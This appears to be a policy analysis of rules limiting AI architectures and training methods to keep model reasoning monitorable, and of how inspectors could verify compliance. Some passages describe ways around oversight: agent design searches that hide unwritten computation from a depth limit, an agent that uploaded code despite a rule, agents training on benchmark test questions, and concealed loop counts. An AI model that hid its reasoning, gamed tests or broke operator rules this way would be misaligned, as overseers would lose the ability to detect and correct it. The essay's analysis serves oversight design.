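A rule on training methods would have to cover reinforcement learning and any model-generated data. It would also need to cover memory and communication between copies, even when a developer adds them without training, because they can leave monitors without text to read. More written reasoning and ordinary tools could stay unrestricted, provided the developer repeats its capability tests.

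A change is routine if it uses only the kinds of graders, data sources and communication that the developer has already tested, in amounts within the tested range; otherwise, it is a new method.

| Route | Routine change | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Data | More text or expert examples from tested kinds of source | Training on the outputs of a model with an unvetted design |
| Reinforcement learning | New tasks with a tested kind of grader | A grader that reads the chain of thought, a penalty on its length, or far more training than the tests covered |
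| Longer reasoning | A higher token limit, or more attempts and checks | Unwritten steps between the written ones |
| Tools and scaffolding | A new tool, or notes in plain text | Memory that the monitor cannot read |
| Many instances | More copies that communicate in text | Copies that exchange internal numbers |
| Faster code | The same outputs from the same inputs, apart from rounding | Code that changes what the model computes or stores |

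By this standard, Mehta and colleagues' training would be routine for a developer that had already vetted reinforcement learning with hidden software tests at that scale. Running a hundred times as much of it would count as a new method, even if the training code stayed the same.

*Self-Harness* describes a procedure that a developer could adapt for routine changes. Each proposed edit comes with a record of the problem it addresses, the part it changes, its expected effect and its risks. The system accepts an edit only if it improves the score on at least one of two sets of tasks without lowering the other. Those scores measure only success at the tasks, so a developer would have to add a test of monitorability and reject any edit that made misbehaviour harder to detect.

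Such a test will have some margin of error, and small losses can add up. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and each routine change reduces that rate by 1% of its current value, too little for the test to detect. After 50 changes, the monitor would catch only about 54%. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that went through full vetting, as well as with the version just before it.

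## Applying the rule to AI systems that do the research

Someone has to decide whether each proposed change to a model is routine or a new method. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People cannot read everything that many agents propose, so the rule has to specify which decisions agents may take alone, which must wait for a person, and what records the company keeps.

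### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% and did not reach AL5 in any measured area.

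According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The index also describes who does the work, not how much each task contributes to a better model.

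If the 90% figure is even roughly right, AI systems collaborate on nearly all research, and nobody can reliably separate AI-designed models from human-designed ones. A company could then avoid a rule that covers only AI-designed models by having an employee sign each proposal. The rule should therefore cover every new design, whether a person or an AI system thought of it.

METR measured the effect on progress instead. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D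 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly through AI helping human researchers.

The estimate depends heavily on how the benchmarks are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated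 this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

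If progress has doubled, a design rule removes a larger share of it than in the earlier estimates for an ordinary year. In the example where compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the logarithms add up to 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71. If capability rises in proportion to this total, as the *Rosetta Stone* study assumes, doubling progress would require a total of 5.42. If compute grew no faster, algorithms would have to supply 5.42 − 1.61 = 3.81, or 3.5 times as much as before. If new architectures still provided 30% of the algorithmic contribution, a rule that excluded them would remove 0.3 × 3.81 / 5.42 = 21% of growth, instead of 12%.

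A rule-maker might prefer to apply the rule only once AI has sped up research by an agreed amount. Anthropic's August risk report shows why such a trigger would cause disputes, and a company deciding whether it had reached the trigger would have an obvious incentive to say no. The public version of the report put the speed-up below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

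### From an idea to a new researcher

A new design becomes more expensive as it advances. An agent first proposes it and trains a small model to see whether it works. If the result is good, the agent trains several larger models to find out whether the advantage lasts. The company then pays for a full training run, and the finished model may join the research on its own successor. A laboratory could divide the decisions like this:

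| Stage | What agents may do alone | What needs human approval | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Propose any design, vetted or not | Nothing | The proposal, its expected benefit, and the model that wrote it |
| Small experiment | Train any design on isolated machines, below a compute limit | More compute, or giving the trained model tools or contact with other agents | The code, the compute, the starting weights and all results, including failures |
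| Scaling test | Train vetted designs at several sizes | Any larger test of an unvetted design | Opaque serial depth, scores with and without written reasoning, and the number of rejected variants |
| Full training run | Adjust settings within tested ranges and repair faults | The start of the run, and any change to the architecture, loop count or type of grader | The final design, every change since approval, and the safety results |
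| Use in research | Give the model tasks that its approval covers | First use, and any wider access | Every job that used the model, and what it changed |

The earlier search for better linear attention by 16 Astra agents would fit this scheme. The agents could have invented their second memory without approval, because their models with 150 million parameters were small experiments. The test at 1.3 billion parameters would have needed a person's approval, because the usual safety tools might miss information in that memory.

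The laboratory should enforce these limits in the software that assigns chips to jobs, as well as in the agents' instructions. Software that blocks unapproved jobs does not depend on the agent's obedience. In a small example from the blog Tech Trenches, the blogger's coding agent twice uploaded code despite a rule, written in capitals, against doing so.

Anthropic already has some of the monitoring and review systems that the rule would need. An automated monitor checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of the most serious. Given these figures, a laboratory should probably reserve human approval for larger tests, full runs and new uses of a model. If people had to approve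 every idea, they would soon be approving summaries they had no time to check.

Approval is also a weak safeguard if one AI system proposes a design, runs the experiments and writes the safety report. The person who approves the design needs some evidence from other sources. The job software can record compute and code automatically, a separate program can calculate depth, and safety researchers can run tests that the system has never seen.

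### Designs that obey the rule and defeat its purpose

Agents that search for better designs try many variants and keep those that score highest. If hidden computation raises the score and the rule does not count it, the agents will tend to keep variants that use it, even if none of them intends to evade the rule.

Suppose the rule allows 100 layers and counts only the layers that each token passes through. To save memory on long texts, an agent adds a compressor, a small four-layer network that condenses the numbers stored for attention after every 100 tokens. At first the compressor summarises each layer's numbers separately. Later the agent tries a version that reads the top layer's output and writes into the store that the bottom layer reads. This version does better on long tasks because the model can carry conclusions forward without writing them out as text.

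Each token still passes through 100 layers, but information can now travel up through all 100, through the compressor's four, and back to the bottom. After 100 compressions, or 10,000 tokens, the longest unwritten path is 100 × 104 = 10,400 layers. An inspector who read only the description of the main network would find nothing wrong, and the compressor would save memory, as stated.

A depth calculation that covered everything the company runs would catch this compressor. The search might then find something that depth largely misses, such as wider layers or messages between copies of the model. Reviewers therefore need the power to reject a design even if it passes the calculation. Redwood's comparison is a reasonable test for them to use. If performance without written reasoning rises much faster than overall performance, they should find out why before approving a larger run. This makes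 the rule less predictable for the company, but an automated search could find ways around a fixed formula.

Testing the winning designs helps less when agents produce them, because agents can produce so many. Suppose a monitorability test wrongly passes 1% of bad designs and its errors are independent. If a human team submits five bad designs, there is about a 5% chance that at least one passes. If agents submit 500, the chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The laboratory should limit how many designs agents can submit to the final test and show the reviewer how many variants failed.

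The score that guides the search should also exclude the final test. Otherwise the search will favour designs that exploit the test's mistakes as well as designs that are actually easier to monitor. Agents on *PostTrainBench* have already raised their scores by training on the test questions.

### Limiting ideas, experiments or full-scale training

A limit on which designs an AI agent may propose would act earliest, but it would be hard to enforce and would do more harm than good. An agent may think of an unvetted design while working on something else, and a design is not yet a dangerous model if nobody has trained it. Safety researchers also need to know which designs are coming so that they can adapt their tools.

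AI systems may be useful enough at this stage that such a ban would have significant drawbacks. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. The result suggests that models can correct some poor decisions, but it doesn't show that they generally have better research judgement, because Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

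Limits on experiment size are easier to enforce because a laboratory can count compute. Safety researchers can practise on small models, which are usually too weak to be dangerous themselves. But agents could stay below a limit on each run by repeatedly saving a model's weights and continuing in a new job, so ten runs could amount to one run ten times the permitted size. The limit should therefore apply to all the compute that went into a model's weights, including compute from earlier runs. With a low limit, researchers would miss designs whose advantage appears only at scale, but a high limit would let a company finish most of its research on a design that it is not yet allowed to use.

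Full-scale runs are the easiest to control because they are few and need a lot of hardware. But by that stage, a company is under much the same pressure to go ahead as it would be if approval depended on test results. Approval decisions are likely to be more independent before the larger scaling tests, when the company would lose less from a refusal. It is probably best to leave ideas unrestricted, allow small experiments, and require approval for unvetted designs from the scaling stage onwards. A second approval before the full run would catch changes made in between.

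### A limit on when a model may do research

The nearest rule in force is a waiting period at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November 2026 in a follow-up to his September essay calling for slower AI development. Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to work on more capable successors. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

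Amodei wants a law that would impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's reasoning. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The law is meant to draw a line somewhere between these extremes.

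*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: a speed limit, risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the pace of the frontier. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and testers could block internal training. The law would therefore add checks to the last two stages of the pipeline but would not specify which architectures agents could propose.

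Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

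Anthropic's 14-day waiting period delays a new model's research but doesn't restrict what it may produce, so on day 15 the model could begin work on a successor that reasons in neuralese. A design rule would let the model start on the first day but require a vetted design for any successor it helped build for use. The wait is simpler because it requires no agreement about which architectures are dangerous. It also delays the new model's work on better data and new reinforcement-learning tasks, which a rule on architecture would not restrict. But 14 days may not be long enough to check the safety tools, and the wait ends then whether or not the tools work.

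Research can also continue with the previous model during the wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added waits to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Häggström's estimate for a 14-day wait was higher, at 84 days, because he assumed six more generations of Claude and no progress during each wait. He still considered the promise hopelessly inadequate. The exact delays depend on uncertain forecasts, but it is hard to see how a short wait could delay superintelligence by much when the previous model is almost as good.

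In June 2026, before Anthropic adopted the wait, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued for a stricter version. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should make sure it cannot use that model itself. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, so he was criticising Anthropic's consistency rather than proposing a safety policy.

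Outsiders also cannot check the waiting period or the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will log which jobs use the new model during the 14-day wait, or publish such a log.

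Letting outside evaluators inspect the record of jobs in the pipeline's final stage would address part of this criticism. The evaluators would also have to judge which jobs really were safety work, which Anthropic now decides for itself. For example, a project to find mistakes in a model's written reasoning could make the model easier to monitor but also make its successor more capable.

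## Checking which architecture and training method a run used

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's waiting period, and a design rule would have the same weakness if they had to take a company's word for what it trained. An inspector would need to establish:

- the structure of the trained model, including how many times it runs each layer
- the training method and data
- whether the model now in use is the one the inspector examined
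- whether the company carried out another run without declaring it.

An inspector cannot tell from a run's total compute what the company trained, how it trained it or which model it now uses. A model that runs its 50 layers four times does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of the same width with 200 layers, so training either on the same text takes about the same compute. A grader that penalises suspicious reasoning may need little more compute than one that ignores it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) points out that permitted and forbidden runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Compute is more useful for finding undeclared runs, because an inspector can check whether the declared jobs account for all the work a company's chips did.

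### Asking the people involved

The least intrusive method is to talk to the staff. An inspector could interview several engineers separately about loop counts and graders and see whether their answers agree. Redwood's disclosure proposal would use such interviews to confirm opaque serial depth. A whistleblower programme gives staff a protected way to report violations that no inspector has thought to ask about, including hidden runs.

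These methods are cheap and need no new technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge them the most readily available way for states to check each other. But it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

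Automating research would make employees less likely to report a run that broke the rule, because fewer of them would know about it. Suppose 50 employees know, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. If AI agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would fall to 14%.

### Putting assessors inside the company

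An embedded assessor works at the company for weeks or months and reads its code, design documents and job records. The assessor can see the architecture and training method directly, since the number of loops, for example, is a setting in the code. The assessor still has to confirm that the code they read is the code that ran. The arrangement takes up the company's staff time and risks leaking its secrets.

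Companies have begun to let in outside assessors, but not yet to check designs. METR's team at Anthropic used internal data and staff interviews, but it was studying the speed of research, and much of its best evidence remains redacted. Anthropic has also pledged to give independent embedded evaluators the same access as employees. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

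On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine first | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
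| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also see a retreat from the promise, and think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine contrasts this with METR's view that outside experimenters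 should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

OpenAI says it designed the terms to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has yet to agree on norms for such work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had raised a model's loop count, Apollo would have to find the change in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this.

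To check a design, an assessor would probably need only the code, settings and job records for a run, not internal messages or everything else an employee can see. But the assessor would have to be free to choose which runs to examine, because one compliant run doesn't show that the others comply. The assessor would also need enough time. The three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong.

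### Re-running part of the training

Repeating an entire training run would test the company's account of it thoroughly, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate that a government would then need as much compute for audits as all AI developers combined. Shavit instead adapted a method that other researchers had devised for proving who trained a model. The company keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. The inspector trains from one checkpoint with the declared data and settings, then compares the result with the next checkpoint.

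The match is approximate because chips introduce small random differences. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate an error by dividing the distance between the recomputed and reported checkpoints by the average distance the two moved from the starting point. If each moved 10 units and they ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance set in advance.

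A few re-runs could easily miss a short violation. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 18 segments. An inspector who re-ran two segments at random would have had an 11% chance of finding a violation confined to one segment. The researchers therefore developed a test that uses less compute, so that every segment can be checked. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than comparable text it has not seen. An inspector can look for this effect with 1% of the data, and checkpoints that a company has made up to fill a gap don't show it. The new tests took 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

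The company must also derive its random seed from a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the dataset. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data would change both, so the company could not easily invent a second training history that led to the same final weights.

Extra data is harder to catch because an inspector cannot test for undeclared text. When the researchers secretly added 5% program code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would have gone undetected. A company might also hide a violation by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

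Reinforcement learning is the largest gap for a rule on training methods. The seed protects against a false history only if the data exists before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own data during training. An inspector could rescore a sample of the model's saved attempts with the declared grader and compare the results with the recorded scores. This would expose a company that had secretly penalised certain reasoning and left the original scores in the record, but not one that had also falsified the scores.

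Choi and colleagues' method requires the company to show an inspector its data, weights and code. Shavit would protect these by running the checks on a neutral cluster of chips with no outside connection. The company would first hand over hashes of the files, and load the files themselves only on that cluster. It would also have to store many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. Choi and colleagues' method has been tested only in the laboratory, on models with up to a billion parameters. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

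### Recording what the chips do

A transcript covers only the runs that a company admits to. To find the others, Shavit proposes that the chips' built-in software pause at random moments and store a hash of the weights in memory. The company would have to produce a transcript that accounts for every hash. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

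The sample can be fairly small. Suppose a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly completes a run of 10^25 operations within a month, which would occupy about 3,800 of them. If a chip stores a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips, or about 3.6% of all the company's chips, will hold at least one hash from the run. An inspector who examined 64 chips a month would have about a 10% chance (0.964^64) of missing the run. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch ten million more powerful chips worldwide for runs of this size, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

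A hash identifies weights, so the same system could show whether the chips serving users hold the model the inspector examined. Without the transcript, the system would not show the architecture. Shavit also suggests storing a copy of the compiled code, which might reveal the number of loops. But he found no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until somebody finds one.

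Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of external device that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips, to see whether it fits the declared job. Analog sensors, such as power meters, would estimate how much work the chips did, to see whether the declared jobs account for it. Inspectors could also classify jobs by their traffic, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). These signals could expose a hidden training run, but a power meter could hardly distinguish a model that runs 50 layers four times from one that runs 200 layers once.

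Hardware methods cost more and are less mature than interviews or code review. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Chips without adequate security might need replacing, and the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips would take another two to five years to develop.

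### Cryptographic proofs

A company could in principle provide a mathematical proof that a stated program produced its model's exact weights from data it had committed to. An inspector could check the proof without repeating the training and, with some kinds of proof, without seeing the data. This could establish the architecture, method and data of a declared run while revealing very little else. It would not expose a run for which the company offered no proof.

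In 2023, Shavit rejected such proofs as far too slow for large training runs, as did Choi and colleagues. None of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose is a proof of this kind. Simpler cryptography, such as hashes and digital signatures, takes little computation and already works. The transcript and chip-log methods depend on it to stop companies from altering their records later.

### Checking a limit of four loops

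Suppose a company declares that its model has 50 layers and runs them at most four times, so each token passes through no more than 200 layers. An inspector cannot confirm this limit from the weights, because the weights file is the same whether the code runs the layers four times or forty.

If the company trained with eight loops and declared four, partial re-computation should expose it. Training with four loops would adjust the weights differently, so the result would not match the reported checkpoint. Choi and colleagues did not test looped models, but a discrepancy this large should be easier to detect than a small amount of extra training data. The transcript would have to give the loop count for every step, since some developers vary it during training, as Huginn's did.

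After training, the company could change the number of loops without touching the weights. The model's hash would still match, so the inspector would have to check the model's answers. The company could record every request and answer, and commit to the record with a hash. The inspector would then re-run a random sample with four loops and compare the results. If the company used eight loops for 1% of requests, the inspector would need to re-run 230 to have a 90% chance of including at least one. Baker and colleagues note that a model's output can vary slightly between runs even when nobody has cheated, which complicates the comparison.

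| What the company does | Hash of the weights | Re-running training segments | Re-running recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and serves with eight loops, declares four | Matches | Should detect it | Should detect it |
| Trains with four loops, serves with eight | Matches | Finds nothing | Should detect it |
| Trains with four, then retrains lightly to use eight | Differs from the inspected model | Detects it only if the company supplies the later transcript | Should detect it |
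| Serves customers with four, uses eight for internal research | Matches | Finds nothing | Detects it only if the record includes internal jobs |

Power meters might provide a separate check, because eight loops take twice as much arithmetic per token as four. But the additional loops reuse weights that the chip may already have fetched, so time and power might not fully double. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use as a problem that researchers still have to solve.

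Before approving the model, the inspector should also run it with more than four loops, because a limit on depth should apply to the most loops the model can use productively. If its answers get worse with the extra loops, the company would gain little by secretly adding them.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that combines several of these methods. Under the treaty, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, which goes much further than a design rule. But the draft also includes a list of approved techniques, and inspectors would have to check architectures and training methods much as they would under a design rule.

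The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. It would also ban further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10^23 operations. Runs above 10^22 operations but within these limits would need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

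Before a run that needs approval, the developer would submit all its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the facility, verify that the code used only techniques on the approved list, and give written permission. A technical body would maintain the list and approve in advance a set of small changes the developer could make during training.

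The list covers architectures, optimizers, data generation and reinforcement-learning algorithms, but not methods that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as prompting. A company could argue that raising the number of loops after training falls under this exception. If the model needed a little retraining to use the extra loops, the company could keep that retraining below 10^22 operations, so it would need no approval.

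Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as compute because better algorithms would undermine the compute limits. They cite the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen 81-fold, so a capability that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at which approval begins. A sudden discovery could do the same with less warning. The treaty would therefore restrict research into:

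- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division would classify each restricted activity as either banned or permitted under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

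The United States and China would check for banned research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. An unfamiliar technique in a run submitted for approval would also be evidence of banned research.

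A state could also request an inspection of a suspected site, which would have to open within 24 hours. Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Under the draft, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Each country's own intelligence gathering would only partly make up for this.

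Scher and colleagues admit that new AI capabilities or development methods could make the treaty less effective. A few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues also say that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They accepted this weakness partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to such research. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A similar treaty would now have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them.

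### Within a company, within a country and between rivals

A willing company could already let outsiders check its compliance with most of a design rule. Assessors who could read the code, choose which runs to examine and sample recorded answers could establish which architecture, loop count and graders a run used. The software that assigns chips to jobs would provide the list of runs to choose from. These checks would catch mistakes and undisclosed departures from the rule, but a company that falsified all its records consistently might deceive the assessors.

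A government could make that deception riskier by requiring companies to keep transcripts and register their chips, taking evidence from engineers under oath, protecting whistleblowers, and re-running training segments on a secure cluster. Most of this needs legislation and trained staff rather than new chips. These checks would be weakest for reinforcement learning, because an inspector can check the recorded scores against the grader but has no established way to prove that the record is complete.

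Rival states each have to assume that the other's government may help to forge records, intimidate witnesses and tamper with chips. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on models, data and code through six largely independent methods: three that rely on hardware, plus whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Until the hardware methods mature, a limit on scale will be easier to verify than a limit on design. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, but satellites can't show details of a model's design, such as how many loops it has. Rivals that wanted a design rule soon would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres to read the training code.

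## Why developers would break the rule, and what could hold them to it

How reliable inspections need to be depends on how much a developer would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if inspectors caught it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a company gains b months of progress by secretly using a forbidden design. If inspectors catch it, it loses L months instead, for example because a regulator halts its training runs. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)b − pL, so cheating pays when

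p < b/(b + L)

A developer that gives up new architectures loses about 1.5 months of progress in an ordinary year, by the earlier estimate. If b = 1.5 and L = 6, the developer gains from cheating on average as long as the chance of detection is below 1.5/7.5, or 20%. In the earlier whistleblower example, the chance of exposure is far above this threshold when 50 employees know (78%), but too low to deter the developer when only five do (14%).

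The threshold rises steeply with the value of the forbidden design.

| What the company gives up | b, in months | Threshold if L = 6 | Penalty that keeps the threshold at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures in an ordinary year | 1.5 | 20% | 6 months |
| The same, on the pessimistic estimate | 4.4 | 42% | 18 months |
| A tenfold gain in efficiency | 10 | 63% | 40 months |
| A fiftyfold gain, the high estimate for the transformer | 17 | 74% | 68 months |

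Regulators are unlikely to stop a company's training for more than five years. So if a design as good as the transformer appeared, inspectors would have to become much better at detecting violations, or the rule-maker would have to find a way to allow it.

A company that believes its rivals are already cheating may have a stronger motive to cheat, because falling behind could drive away customers and investors. The belief would not change the threshold if the company valued 1.5 months of relative progress equally whether they put it ahead or kept it from falling behind. But if it values avoiding a 1.5-month lag as much as gaining a three-month lead, the threshold rises to 3/9, or 33%. If it also expects a regulator to halve the penalty when everyone is guilty, the threshold rises to 50%.

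*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives similar thresholds for two players who are each either always safe or always unsafe. Safety is the better choice against a safe rival once an unsafe player's risk of losing everything reaches about 52%, but against an unsafe rival the risk has to reach 92%. Between those figures, both players being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

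Suspicion that rivals are cheating can also be a reason to comply, if cheats who are caught lose their whole market share to the compliant teams. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this penalty. Its formulas imply that, with two teams, if cheating doubles a team's speed and the cost of precautions is ignored, the chance of detection needed to deter a team is 25% when its rival complies and only 14% when its rival cheats. The chance needed is lower in the second case because a compliant team may gain the cheat's customers. A fine that left the cheat's product on sale would not have this effect.

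### What race theory adds

The threshold formula takes the gain from cheating as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how that gain depends on the race. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

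If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Keeping to vetted designs is a form of safety, so the temptation to break the rule depends on how much better the forbidden designs are. A rule that excluded only designs with small advantages would be easier to sustain and would sacrifice less performance.

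Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous.

That model covers a single race without inspectors, in which nobody can respond to a rival's cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a contest that continues over time. Each of two firms can set its development speed anywhere from zero to a fixed maximum and change it at any moment, while safety advances steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

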